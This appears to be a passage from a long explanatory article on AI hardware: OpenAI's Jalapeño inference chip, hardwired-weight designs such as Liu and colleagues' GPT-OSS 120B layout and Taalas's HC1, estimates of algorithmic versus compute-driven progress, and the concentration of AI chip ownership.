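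Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as Nvidia's system when serving many users, and its lead is larger when speed matters most. OpenAI also reports gains of 54 to 104 times, measured at the highest speed Nvidia's system can reach. At that speed, Nvidia's system serves a single user, while Jalapeño still serves many. These larger figures are correct for that speed but are a poor guide to ordinary use.

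These tests ran without speculative decoding. Speculative decoding improved the GB300's results on DeepSeek R1, but Jalapeño without it was still about 1.5 times ahead per kilowatt, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

All the figures come from OpenAI. Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models' answers were as accurate as on Nvidia's chips, but they did not run their full test suite. They also object that short, single exchanges are easier to tune for than long sessions with coding agents.

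Rated chip power also excludes much of the power a rack uses. Shan and colleagues put the power use of a rack of 128 chips and its host computers at about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia's racks also have such overheads, though not necessarily in the same proportion.

Jalapeño is barely in service so far. OpenAI planned a limited number of systems for the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most production to come in late 2027. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training.

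### Nine months, and what AI contributed

OpenAI says it took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when a design goes to the factory, in nine months. That count starts when engineers began writing the detailed description of the circuits. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025, close to the 15 months that Google's much simpler first TPU took.

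OpenAI attributes the speed of development partly to its own models and partly to Broadcom's experience. Nobody has built the same chip without AI, so the number of months saved is unknown. The effect on the circuits is easier to measure, because engineers can compare two versions of the same unit. OpenAI's models proposed changes to adders, multipliers and number conversion. 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), citing a paper that OpenAI published in November, reports that one multiplier became about 15 percent smaller and took one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that such changes made the vector unit's logic 13 percent smaller and the matrix unit's 10 percent smaller.

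These gains are useful but small compared with the other differences between chips. If the two units filled half the chip, the changes would free about 6 percent of its area. Shan and colleagues expect a second version of the silicon, already in the factory, to do about 25 percent more work per watt than the first.

AI's contribution to software may matter more. With Codex, OpenAI got good performance within two months from three models that it had not planned for. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts, though the experts had had only months to learn the chip. Designers can now take more risk on hardware that is fast but tedious to program, which was a poor product when every customer had to hire specialists. OpenAI built Jalapeño on the assumption that AI would do the tedious programming.

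AI models can also improve the design of programmable chips. OpenAI's models improved important blocks of AMD's leading GPU, which AMD had already heavily optimised, by up to 14 percent on a combined measure of power, speed and area. AMD has included some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacture.

### Different chips for prompts and answers

Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory speed, so an operator could use a different chip for each. Nvidia has announced Rubin CPX, a version of its Rubin GPU for processing prompts, and plans to use Groq's chips to divide the work further. OpenAI decided against using separate chips for the two phases with Jalapeño because the balance between them keeps changing.

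A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose a specialised chip is s times as fast at its own phase as a general chip, and the operator makes a fraction x of the chips prompt chips. If prompts account for a share p of the work, the output compared with the same number of general chips is the smaller of

s × x / p and s × (1 − x) / (1 − p)

If s = 1.5 and the specialised fleet is split evenly, it does 1.5 times as much work as the general fleet when prompts are half the work. At 60 percent the ratio falls to 1.25, and at 75 percent the two fleets are equal, because the prompt chips can't keep up and many of the others are idle. Above 75 percent, the general fleet does more.

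Splitting also means moving each user's cache from one chip to the other. For Llama 3 8B with a 128,000-token text, the cache is 17.2 gigabytes, which would take 115 milliseconds to move over a link as slow as a Cerebras wafer's.

Shan and colleagues accept that separate pools can be the better choice when demand is large and predictable. Operators of ordinary GPUs already use them with good results, and because both pools use the same chips, software can move a GPU from one to the other when the mix of work changes. An operator who buys two kinds of chip can't do this for as long as the chips are in use. OpenAI is still partly taking the two-chip approach, and will have Cerebras wafers for its fastest service and Jalapeño for the rest.

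### Comparing chips in the field

Two well-known public benchmarks cover this work. MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, fixes the models and the accuracy they must reach, and companies submit results for their own systems. Rivals can check the submissions, but a company that expects a poor result need not submit one. InferenceX, run by SemiAnalysis, measures total output at many speeds per user, so it shows the trade-off between the two that batching creates, but it can only cover chips that are available to its testers.

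The table keeps apart the results that SemiAnalysis measured and those that came from makers. NAND Research's *Google Cloud* gives the TPU figures.

| Comparison | Ratio | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack against H100, output per GPU at 40 tokens a second per user | 20 | SemiAnalysis |
| The same at 120 tokens a second per user | 100 | SemiAnalysis |
| Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack against GB200, output per megawatt | 5.4 | Nvidia and its customer CoreWeave |
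| Jalapeño against GB300, peak output per kilowatt of chip power | 1.5 to 1.7 | OpenAI, with some runs witnessed by SemiAnalysis |
| TPU 8i against the previous TPU, inference per dollar | 1.8 | Google |
| TPU 8t against the previous TPU, training per dollar | about 2.7 | Google |

The largest performance ratios are between generations of programmable GPUs. The GB300 has twice the rated power of the H100, but it still performed 10 to 50 times better per watt in the SemiAnalysis tests. The gain comes from 4-bit numbers, faster memory and fast links among 72 GPUs. A specialised chip with a twofold advantage over current GPUs would lose it if the chip arrived one such generation late.

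Timing also accounts for much of Jalapeño's lead, because the chip has newer manufacturing and memory than the GB300. Based on the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, Jalapeño can do about 19,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second per rated kilowatt, and the GB300 about 11,000 trillion. The ratio is 1.8, slightly more than Jalapeño's measured advantage in peak output. Nvidia's Rubin, which uses the same manufacturing process as Jalapeño, reaches 15,000 to 19,000 trillion per kilowatt. The inference-only chip therefore has little or no lead in arithmetic per watt over a programmable GPU of its own generation.

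Jalapeño's short response times are harder to attribute to newer parts. It reads memory 1.9 times as fast as a GB300 but finished single requests about 3.5 times as fast. The runs may have used different numbers of chips, but the gap is what one would expect if the core and memory slices cut the time circuits spend waiting. Compared with early results for Rubin, OpenAI's figures for Jalapeño show more output per megawatt and about the same output per dollar. Only Rubin used speculative decoding, and both chips had immature software.

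Price also complicates the comparison. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's profit margin, which is lower than Nvidia's and unrelated to specialisation. Isolating the effect of specialisation would require two chips built with the same process, memory, budget and software effort, which no company has a commercial reason to make.

### Have successful chips become more programmable?

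Chipmakers have mostly widened the range of models their chips can run while adding fixed circuits for the steps those models share. The TPU added support for training after its first generation, Trainium added support for inference, and Etched now promises to run more than transformers. Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño "a generalized inference chip", and OpenAI's engineers got the video game *Doom* running on it at 36 frames a second by prompting Codex.

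Over the same years, designers built more of the data movement and low-precision arithmetic into circuits, such as the TPU 8i's unit for combining results. Google also returned to making separate chips, and Nvidia's chips lost 64-bit arithmetic, so each chip does fewer things well. The successful designs can now run a wider range of language models but are less suitable for other work.

The evidence for this pattern comes from chips that lasted. Shan and colleagues mention that Meta's and Microsoft's AI chip programmes have struggled despite starting much earlier. There is even less data on start-ups that closed, so the failures could include flexible designs as well as narrow ones. Taalas is betting against this pattern by building a single model into each chip.

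## Chips with one model built in

When a chip generates an answer for a single user, it spends most of the time reading the model's weights from memory. Building the weights into the circuit removes this step, but the designers have to choose the model before the chip is manufactured.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for building in GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion 4-bit weights that anyone can download. The design is a simulated layout that nobody has manufactured. The start-up Taalas has made a working chip, but for a much smaller model.

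### Weights in the wiring

The obvious method is to give every weight its own small circuit that multiplies by that one number and adds the result to a running sum. Each circuit takes more than 200 transistors, so 120 billion weights would need about 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, or more than 200 of the largest chips a factory can print. Every chip would hold different weights and so need its own set of photomasks. At about $30 million a set, the masks alone would cost over $6 billion.

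Liu and colleagues avoid most of this circuitry by using the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. A neuron in the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. Many inputs share the same weight value, so the circuit can add those inputs first and multiply the sum once.

Suppose a neuron has the inputs 5, 1, 4 and 6, with the weights 3, 2, 3 and 2. The usual calculation takes four multiplications:

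5×3 + 1×2 + 4×3 + 6×2 = 41

In the hardwired design, wires carry the 5 and the 4 to a region of the chip that multiplies by 3, and the 1 and the 6 to a region that multiplies by 2. Two multiplications are then enough:

3×(5 + 4) + 2×(1 + 6) = 41

An input's weight depends only on which region of the chip its wire leads to, and the chip doesn't store the weight as a number. Changing a weight from 3 to 2 means moving the wire.

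The inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, which simplifies the circuit further. Each region only has to count how many of its wires carry a one. In binary, the four inputs are 101, 001, 100 and 110.

| Digit | Ones in region 3 | Ones in region 2 | 3 × first count + 2 × second | Multiplied by the digit's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Twos | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fours | 2 | 1 | 8 | 32 |
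| Total | | | | 41 |

A neuron in GPT-OSS 120B has 2,880 inputs, so for each digit the circuit needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. In a test layout of a small matrix, the design took up a fifteenth of the area of the obvious method, and slightly less than the on-chip memory needed just to store the same weights.

### Sharing the masks

The smaller circuits fit on 16 chips, but 16 full sets of masks would still cost $480 million. Liu and colleagues reduced this cost by choosing where to put the wires that encode the weights.

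A factory builds a chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. The lowest layers have the finest details and must be printed with extreme ultraviolet light, whose masks cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. The wires in the upper layers are coarse enough to print with cheaper masks. Liu and colleagues put all the model's weights in metal layers 8 to 11. The layers below are identical on all 16 chips, and the chips can share 60 of the 70 masks.

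On their figures, the 60 shared masks cost about $27.7 million and the ten that differ cost about $2.3 million per chip.

| Design | Estimated cost of masks |
|---|---|
| One circuit per weight | over $6 billion |
| Weights in the wiring, a full set of masks for each chip | $480 million |
| Weights in the upper wiring, other masks shared | $64.6 million |
| New weights for the same 16 chips | $36.9 million |

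Wafers, testing, packaging, licences, design tools and services bring the total one-off cost to $184 million. A new set of weights costs $44.3 million in all. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues lowered the $184 million estimate to between $59 million and $124 million. Their 2025 estimates for other models range from $38 million for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 to $462 million for the trillion-weight Kimi K2.

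New weights are cheap only if the new model has the same shape as the old one, because the shared layers fix the number of inputs per neuron and the way data moves between layers. Liu and colleagues leave changes of shape to future work. A successor with a different kind of attention, such as DeepSeek's V4, would require redoing much of the design work.

### The 5,555-fold speed-up

Liu and colleagues report that their 16 chips would produce 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times as many as one of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. This implies that the H100 produced only 45 tokens a second.

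The baseline of 45 tokens a second is very low. It looks like the speed for a single user, whereas 249,960 is the total for up to 216 texts moving through the chips at once. An H100 can read all 60 gigabytes of the model's weights about 56 times a second. If 50 users shared each reading, its memory would allow up to 2,800 tokens a second in total, before counting the users' caches. The hardwired system would be about 90 times faster than that, or less than six times faster per chip.

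The comparison with Cerebras's wafer has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues report an 85-fold advantage over the 2,940 tokens a second they measured on Cerebras's public service. But if 216 texts share the hardwired chips' 249,960 tokens a second, each gets about 1,160, so a single user would wait more than twice as long for an answer as on Cerebras.

The estimated cost advantage is much smaller than the speed advantage. Over three years with yearly updates, the 2025 version gives the hardwired system 8.57 times as much output per dollar as a cluster of H100s. This advantage disappears if an H100 produces 386 tokens a second, 8.57 times the 45 used in the comparison, which it should easily do when serving many users. The revised version raises the advantage to between 42 and 80 times but keeps the same speed comparison. An H100 would cancel the new advantage at roughly 1,900 to 3,600 tokens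 a second, and the limit that memory sets on its output when serving 50 users falls within that range.

The hardwired design's energy savings are also less clear against newer chips. Its simulated output, divided by the power of its 16 chips, is about 51,000 tokens a second per kilowatt. In OpenAI's tests of the same model, Nvidia's GB200 reached about 45,000 and OpenAI's Jalapeño about 85,000. Most of the tokens in those tests were in prompts, which programmable chips can process very efficiently. The hardwired design processes prompt tokens through the same pipeline as answer tokens, at the same rate. It might therefore save little or no energy on requests with long prompts and short answers, although it should do better when most of the work is generating answers. The GB200 and Jalapeño also benefit from newer manufacturing.

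Liu and colleagues placed and wired the circuits with commercial design tools for a 5-nanometre process, and the layout passed the standard checks for manufacture. They simulated the links between chips separately. They have not yet added the spare circuits and error correction that would let a chip work despite manufacturing faults.

### Taalas's HC1

Taalas, founded in Toronto in 2023, showed in February 2026 that a hardwired language model can work in practice. Its HC1 chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user.

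Taalas stores weights in a form of read-only memory instead of using Liu and colleagues' wiring method. Each weight cell holds four bits, and a single transistor does the multiplication, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The whole chip has 53 billion transistors, fewer than seven for each of the model's 8 billion weights. As in Liu and colleagues' design, most of the chip stays the same from one model to the next. Only two of the Taalas chip's more than 100 layers change (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

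Taalas co-founder Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the company can turn a previously unseen model into a chip in two months. A team of 24 spent $30 million on the first product. The newsletter AI Central reports that only one engineer works on software, part-time. A chip that always does the same calculation does not need the hundreds of tuned kernels that other new chips require.

This simplicity came with some loss of accuracy. When Taalas began the design, there was no standard format for weights with very few bits, so it used its own 3-bit format along with some 6-bit weights. Bajic acknowledges that the answers are somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. The next generation will use standard 4-bit numbers.

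Users can still adjust the model through low-rank adapters, which add a small correction to a large matrix of fixed weights. If W is the fixed matrix and x the input, the chip calculates

output = Wx + B(Ax)

A and B are two thin matrices that the user can train and replace. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, where A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, the adapter has only 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent as many. This is enough to teach a model a writing style or a narrow task, but not to turn a small model from 2024 into a leading one. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* overstates the possibilities by calling them "endless".

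### How fast and how cheap

The published comparisons give very different ratios because each uses a different rival.

| HC1 compared with | Speed for one user |
|---|---|
| Cerebras | about 8 times as fast |
| Nvidia B200 | 28 times |
| Nvidia H200 | 73 times |

The B200 figure comes from ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200*, which compares the HC1's 16,960 tokens a second with the B200's 594. The H200 ratio implies that the H200 produces about 230 tokens a second. With 4-bit weights, its memory would allow up to 1,200, so the HC1 would be about 14 times faster than the H200's maximum speed for one user. Batching makes the gap in total output smaller.

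Taalas ran the HC1 and B200 tests itself, but outsiders can check the speed because the company put a public chatbot online. The software developer Willison (2026) tried it and wrote in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that it was so fast that a video would look "more like a screenshot". Outsiders can't use the chatbot to check Taalas's other main claims, that the hardware costs a twentieth as much to build as its rivals' and uses a tenth of the power.

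The Kaitchup estimates that the HC1 costs $0.0075 per million tokens to run and calls it 13 times cheaper than Cerebras, which charged $0.10 for the same model. This compares a running cost with a selling price, which also has to cover Cerebras's other expenses and any profit.

### The second model and AMD

The HC1 doesn't yet prove the two-month claim. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, so the model was 19 months old when the chip appeared. Some of that time went into designing the shared layers, a step Taalas needs to do only once per generation. The time it takes to deliver a second model will be a better test of the claim.

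In February, Bajic expected Taalas to have a medium-sized reasoning model in its laboratory in the spring and in service soon afterwards, followed in the winter by a leading model on its second-generation chip, HC2. In August, SiliconANGLE described HC2 as a chip for models of about 20 billion weights. Neither that article, AMD's announcement the same month, nor press coverage of the completed purchase in November mentioned a second model in service. Taalas appears to have missed its spring target, at least for a public release.

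At 20 billion weights per chip, a leading model would need dozens of chips. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would need 34, and Kimi K2, with a trillion, would need 50. The Kaitchup reports that Taalas simulated a multi-chip version of R1 that generated about 12,000 tokens a second for one user, at a cost of 7.6 cents per million tokens. Those chips would have to exchange data for every token, which the single-chip HC1 does not have to do.

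AMD agreed to buy Taalas on 6 August and completed the purchase on 17 November (AMD, 2026). 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that the price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on Taalas meeting certain conditions. Taalas had raised about $219 million from investors.

AMD plans to include the technology in its future accelerators and to sell systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs. It hasn't committed to single-model chips. Its announcement describes technology that "optimizes inference dataflows", which could also apply to a chip with replaceable weights. The price shows that a large GPU maker values the technology and the team, but it gives little indication of whether customers will buy a chip that can't change models.

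### When new weights pay for themselves

The simple break-even rule also applies to new weights, and Liu and colleagues' cost table gives a way to measure the yearly saving. A cluster of 10,000 H100s costs $530 million to buy and run for three years, or about $17,700 a year per GPU. If the hardwired chips replace N of them for L years, new weights pay off when

N × $17,700 × L > $44.3 million

To recover the cost in one year, N, the number of H100s replaced, must be at least 2,500. By Liu and colleagues' speed comparison, a single 16-chip system replaces 5,555 H100s and recovers the cost in under six months. If each H100 instead produces 2,800 tokens a second, one system replaces only about 90. The owner would then need 28 systems to replace 2,500 H100s, all busy with the same model, and would have to pay for the extra 27.

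The years of use begin when the chips arrive, not when the model is released. The next table shows how many H100s the chips must replace, depending on how long people want to use the model and how long the chips take to make.

| Model in demand for | Chips ready after 2 months | Chips ready after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7,500 | never pays |
| 12 months | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 24 months | 1,400 | 1,700 |

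Fast manufacturing matters most for short-lived models. Cutting the manufacturing delay from six months to two lowers the threshold by 40 percent for a model that lasts one year, but by less than 20 percent for one that lasts two years.

All these thresholds assume that the successor model has the same shape. If it needed a completely new chip design, the chips would have to recover up to $184 million, the cost of about 10,400 H100s for a year. The calculation also ignores the remaining value of the replaced GPUs.

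A smaller model needs far less demand to justify its own chip. At Liu and colleagues' prices, one upper-layer mask costs about $230,000. Taalas changes two masks for each model, which would cost about $460,000, the yearly cost of 26 H100s. Wafers, testing and packaging would add to this, but a model that fits on one chip could recover its costs with a modest number of regular users.

### How long a model lasts

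Liu and colleagues, like Lu, point out that one language model can now do work that once needed many separate programs, and they argue that this makes hardwiring reasonable. Large AI companies also tend to serve only a few models of their own, and their GPUs read the same unchanged weights billions of times.

Small models can stay in use for a long time. Cerebras was still selling access to Llama 3.1 8B when the HC1 came out, 19 months after Meta released the model. A company that uses a model to extract dates from invoices may have no reason to replace it if it already works well. The company can put new information into the prompt and make small changes through adapters.

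Leading models are replaced much sooner. Liu and colleagues priced a chip for Kimi K2 in August 2025, and within a year the model's developer had released K2.5 and K3. By August 2026, SemiAnalysis no longer counted K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B or DeepSeek R1 among the leading open models. Customers who pay for the best answers can switch to a new model on the day it is released, and a company with GPUs can keep serving them by loading the new weights. A company with hardwired chips has to wait at least two months, and any serious fault in the old model's weights stays in the chips it already has.

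GPUs also improve while a hardwired chip is in service, so a chip designed to outperform one generation of GPUs may compete with the next for most of its life.

Long texts are also a difficulty, because a hardwired chip doesn't need to read weights but must still read each user's key-value cache. In Liu and colleagues' layout, the hardwired circuits take up 69 percent of each chip's area but use only 25 percent of its power. Most of the remaining power goes to storing and moving the cache and to exchanging data between chips.

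The 16 chips have 5.1 gigabytes of fast on-chip memory for caches, enough for only a few hundred tokens per user when 216 users share it. The caches for longer texts overflow into the slower memory beside the chips, and memory speed then limits the hardwired system much as it limits a GPU. Liu and colleagues tested texts of 2,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of the length of the median coding request in Xie and colleagues' sample.

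AMD's plan to combine Taalas's technology with GPUs could reduce both problems. In speculative decoding, for example, a hardwired draft model could predict tokens for a large model on GPUs to check. At the HC1's speed, seven predictions would take about 0.4 milliseconds. The GPUs would hold the large model's caches, and their owner could replace that model at any time. The old hardwired model would make more wrong predictions after such a change, which would slow the system but not make its answers worse, provided both models divide text into tokens the same way.

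## Where AI capability is located

The location of an AI capability can mean the layer of the system that produces it, the institution that controls it, or the place where it runs. With GPUs, these can change separately. An operator can load new weights without changing the circuits, and an owner can rent the chips to another company without moving them. When a model's weights are hardwired into a chip, whoever has the chip also has the weights.

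AI capability depends on the circuits, the weights, and the software around the model, such as search tools and the programs that let it work as an agent. Nobody can measure directly how much each layer contributes to an answer, because none of them produces an answer alone. Researchers have instead tried to estimate how much of the improvement in AI over time came from more computing and how much from better algorithms.

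### More computing and better algorithms

The best-known estimate is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, a team led by the research group Epoch AI. They analysed hundreds of language models and counted as algorithmic progress whatever improvement the extra training computation did not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the simplest formula of this kind:

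C = A × T

Here T is training computation, C is an index of capability, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers calculate A by dividing C by T. Economists measure productivity similarly, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital.

Ho and colleagues estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the computation that developers used rose about 10 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computation accounts for about three fifths of the combined gain and algorithms for two fifths. By Dally's figures, the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip rose a thousandfold over the same years. Even if training benefited from all of that speedup, the remaining factor of 10,000 in computation came from using more chips for longer.

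Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing older networks with the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raise the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000.

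They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time, was the usual design for language before the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage seemed to grow with scale.

Such growth follows if the two networks improve at different rates. Suppose, for illustration, that a transformer's error falls in proportion to C^(−0.10) and an LSTM's to C^(−0.08), where C now stands for computation. If the LSTM needs f times as much computation to match the transformer's error, then f grows in proportion to C^0.2, where C is the LSTM's computation. Each 100,000-fold increase in the LSTM's training budget therefore makes f ten times larger.

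Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the training budgets of 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency | Depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Other improvements in the study | 2.6 times | Hardly |
| All together | about 3,360 times | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. A small developer using 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculate Moore's law implies for hardware over a decade.

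### The dispute over scale

Ho and colleagues considered scale-dependent progress but left it out of their main model. When they let the rates of improvement change over time, the fitted changes were tiny, and one version predicted new results about as poorly as a model with no algorithmic progress.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar assumption in a newer estimate. It relates capability to the logarithm of training computation by a straight line:

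capability = k × log(computation) + b

The main analysis assumes that better algorithms raise the intercept b, which lifts the whole line and helps every developer equally. The paper also discusses a more complicated case in which they raise the slope k, which makes the line steeper and helps the largest developers most.

Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. In historical data, the largest models are also the newest, so the effects of scale and time are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could lower the 22,000 figure about tenfold. Their experiments avoid this problem, but the largest network had only 29 million weights, and for the 2023 figures they extrapolate to budgets of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. In sensitivity tests, scale-dependent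 changes still accounted for most of the gain when the difference between the two rates was changed by a quarter, although the exact multiple could change a lot.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says research from 2025 "conclusively" refuted the simple formula. That seems too strong for an extrapolation of this size. The growing gap between LSTMs and transformers is good evidence that some algorithms help large developers more, but the factor of 352 is only a rough estimate.

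The size of an efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models whose efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year. The models' advantage over an ordinary transformer of the same size stays at a factor of two.

All these studies count operations, so they leave out how well an algorithm suits the chip. During training, an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, which leaves much of a GPU idle. A transformer can process a whole text at once, so its advantage was probably larger in time or money than in operations. That extra gain depends on both the algorithm and the chip.

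### A general model on a narrow chip

Liu and colleagues, who designed the hardwired version of GPT-OSS 120B, argue that generality is moving from chips and programs into the model. A chip that runs only a single, fixed language model can now translate a text, pick out the names in it and judge whether a review is favourable.

They are right about the range of tasks, as Taalas's chip shows. But a model that can do many tasks today may still be a poor choice next year. Liu and colleagues assume that a leading model stays in use for about three years and receives new weights once a year. They estimate that the yearly updates alone reduce the hardwired system's advantage in output per dollar from 12.65 times to 8.57 times, a loss of about a third. Some developers, such as Kimi's, revise their models more often, which would reduce the advantage further.

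Customers seem willing to pay a good deal for better models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, amid rapidly growing demand for leading models in coding and agent work. This growth is some evidence against another claim by Liu and colleagues, that competition between models is shifting from capability to efficiency, which would make a fixed model a safer choice.

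Software around a fixed model can partly compensate for the model's age. A search tool can supply recent facts, and a better agent program can divide a job into steps the model can manage. Other improvements need new weights. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to using up to ten times more computation in the original training. A chip with an older model built in could gain from this move only as far as its small adapters allow.

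A narrow chip can therefore serve a general purpose, but mainly for customers who don't need the newest model.

### GPUs for many buyers and chips for one company

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. One seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

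Nvidia's GPUs, which many companies could buy, made up more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Amazon's Trainium chips at a single campus in Indiana added about 500,000. So at least a fifth of the total was in chips that Google or Amazon had designed for its own data centres.

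GPUs are available to many buyers, but ownership is concentrated in a few large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone held about a quarter, mainly because of its TPUs.

These shares can change quickly. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of capacity is less than a year old at any time. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by You, reports that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about half the capacity of all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025.

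### Buying, renting and keeping a chip in-house

A company that buys GPUs can install them in its own building, write its own kernels and resell the chips later. A company that rents TPUs from Google Cloud can train and run its own models, but Google sets the price and decides how many chips are available. When a company keeps a chip entirely for itself, outsiders can use only the services it runs on that chip. If OpenAI does this with Jalapeño, customers will be able to use OpenAI's models but not run a competing model on the same hardware.

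Fewer outsiders write code for a chip they can't buy, so its maker has to do more of the software work that researchers did for CUDA.

Until 2026 Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs, and everyone else rented them. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Google would start selling complete systems to several customers, including Meta and Anthropic, which wanted at least a million TPUs. Broadcom will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, in addition to 1 gigawatt in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.

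These agreements let a competitor of Google build its models on Google's chips without depending entirely on Google's data centres. They also give large customers an alternative to mention when they negotiate with Nvidia. But CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the financing for Anthropic's first gigawatt came to $35 billion, so a small laboratory still has to rent TPUs. Google also still decides what the next TPU will do.

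A company that owns general-purpose chips can also rent them to another AI developer. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of the larger Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic could use the chips because they run any developer's models. If the chips had been built to run only xAI's model, xAI could have sold Anthropic only that model's outputs.

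### Data centres, company premises and personal devices

Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so developers put them in very large sites. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Inference is easier to spread out because each user's question is a separate job, and the hardware needs only enough memory for the model's weights and that user's text.

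Anyone can download the weights of many good models, but the hardware needed to run them depends on their size. A model with 8 billion 4-bit weights occupies 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory can generate at most 25 tokens a second with this model. A model with a trillion such weights needs a server with several data-centre chips. A hospital or bank could keep such a server on its premises, but few individuals could.

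Newer models often need far more tokens per task because they reason at length or work as agents. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, examines what happens if developers improve AI mainly by using more computation to run models, and less by enlarging the initial training. According to the analysis, the effects depend on where the extra inference takes place.

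If more of the computation takes place when customers use the model, downloadable weights become somewhat less important, because a copy is worth less to someone who can't afford to run it at length. The first models to match human ability would also have less impact, presumably because they would cost too much to run in large numbers. According to the analysis, there would be less need for power-intensive data centres, which makes sense if operators can divide separate jobs among smaller sites.

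Cheap inference chips would partly reverse the effect on downloadable weights. The laptop would take 11 hours to finish a million-token task, but Taalas's HC1 would take about a minute with a model of the same size. If such chips became common in offices and personal devices, people could run long tasks without a cloud company. But the chip's maker would choose the model, and someone would still have to train it.

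The outcome is less clear if developers use the extra inference during training, for example to produce long solutions from which the next model learns. GovAI considers effects ranging from a return to larger initial training runs to a form of recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to train a better one. In either case the additional computing would happen inside the laboratories, so cheap chips elsewhere would do little to spread the ability to create leading models. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, publishing the algorithms wouldn't spread that ability much either, because small developers would gain less from them.

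AI computing power may well become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power were to quadruple each year while the world's tripled, a 20 percent share would grow to about 40 percent in two and a half years.

### American and Chinese sites

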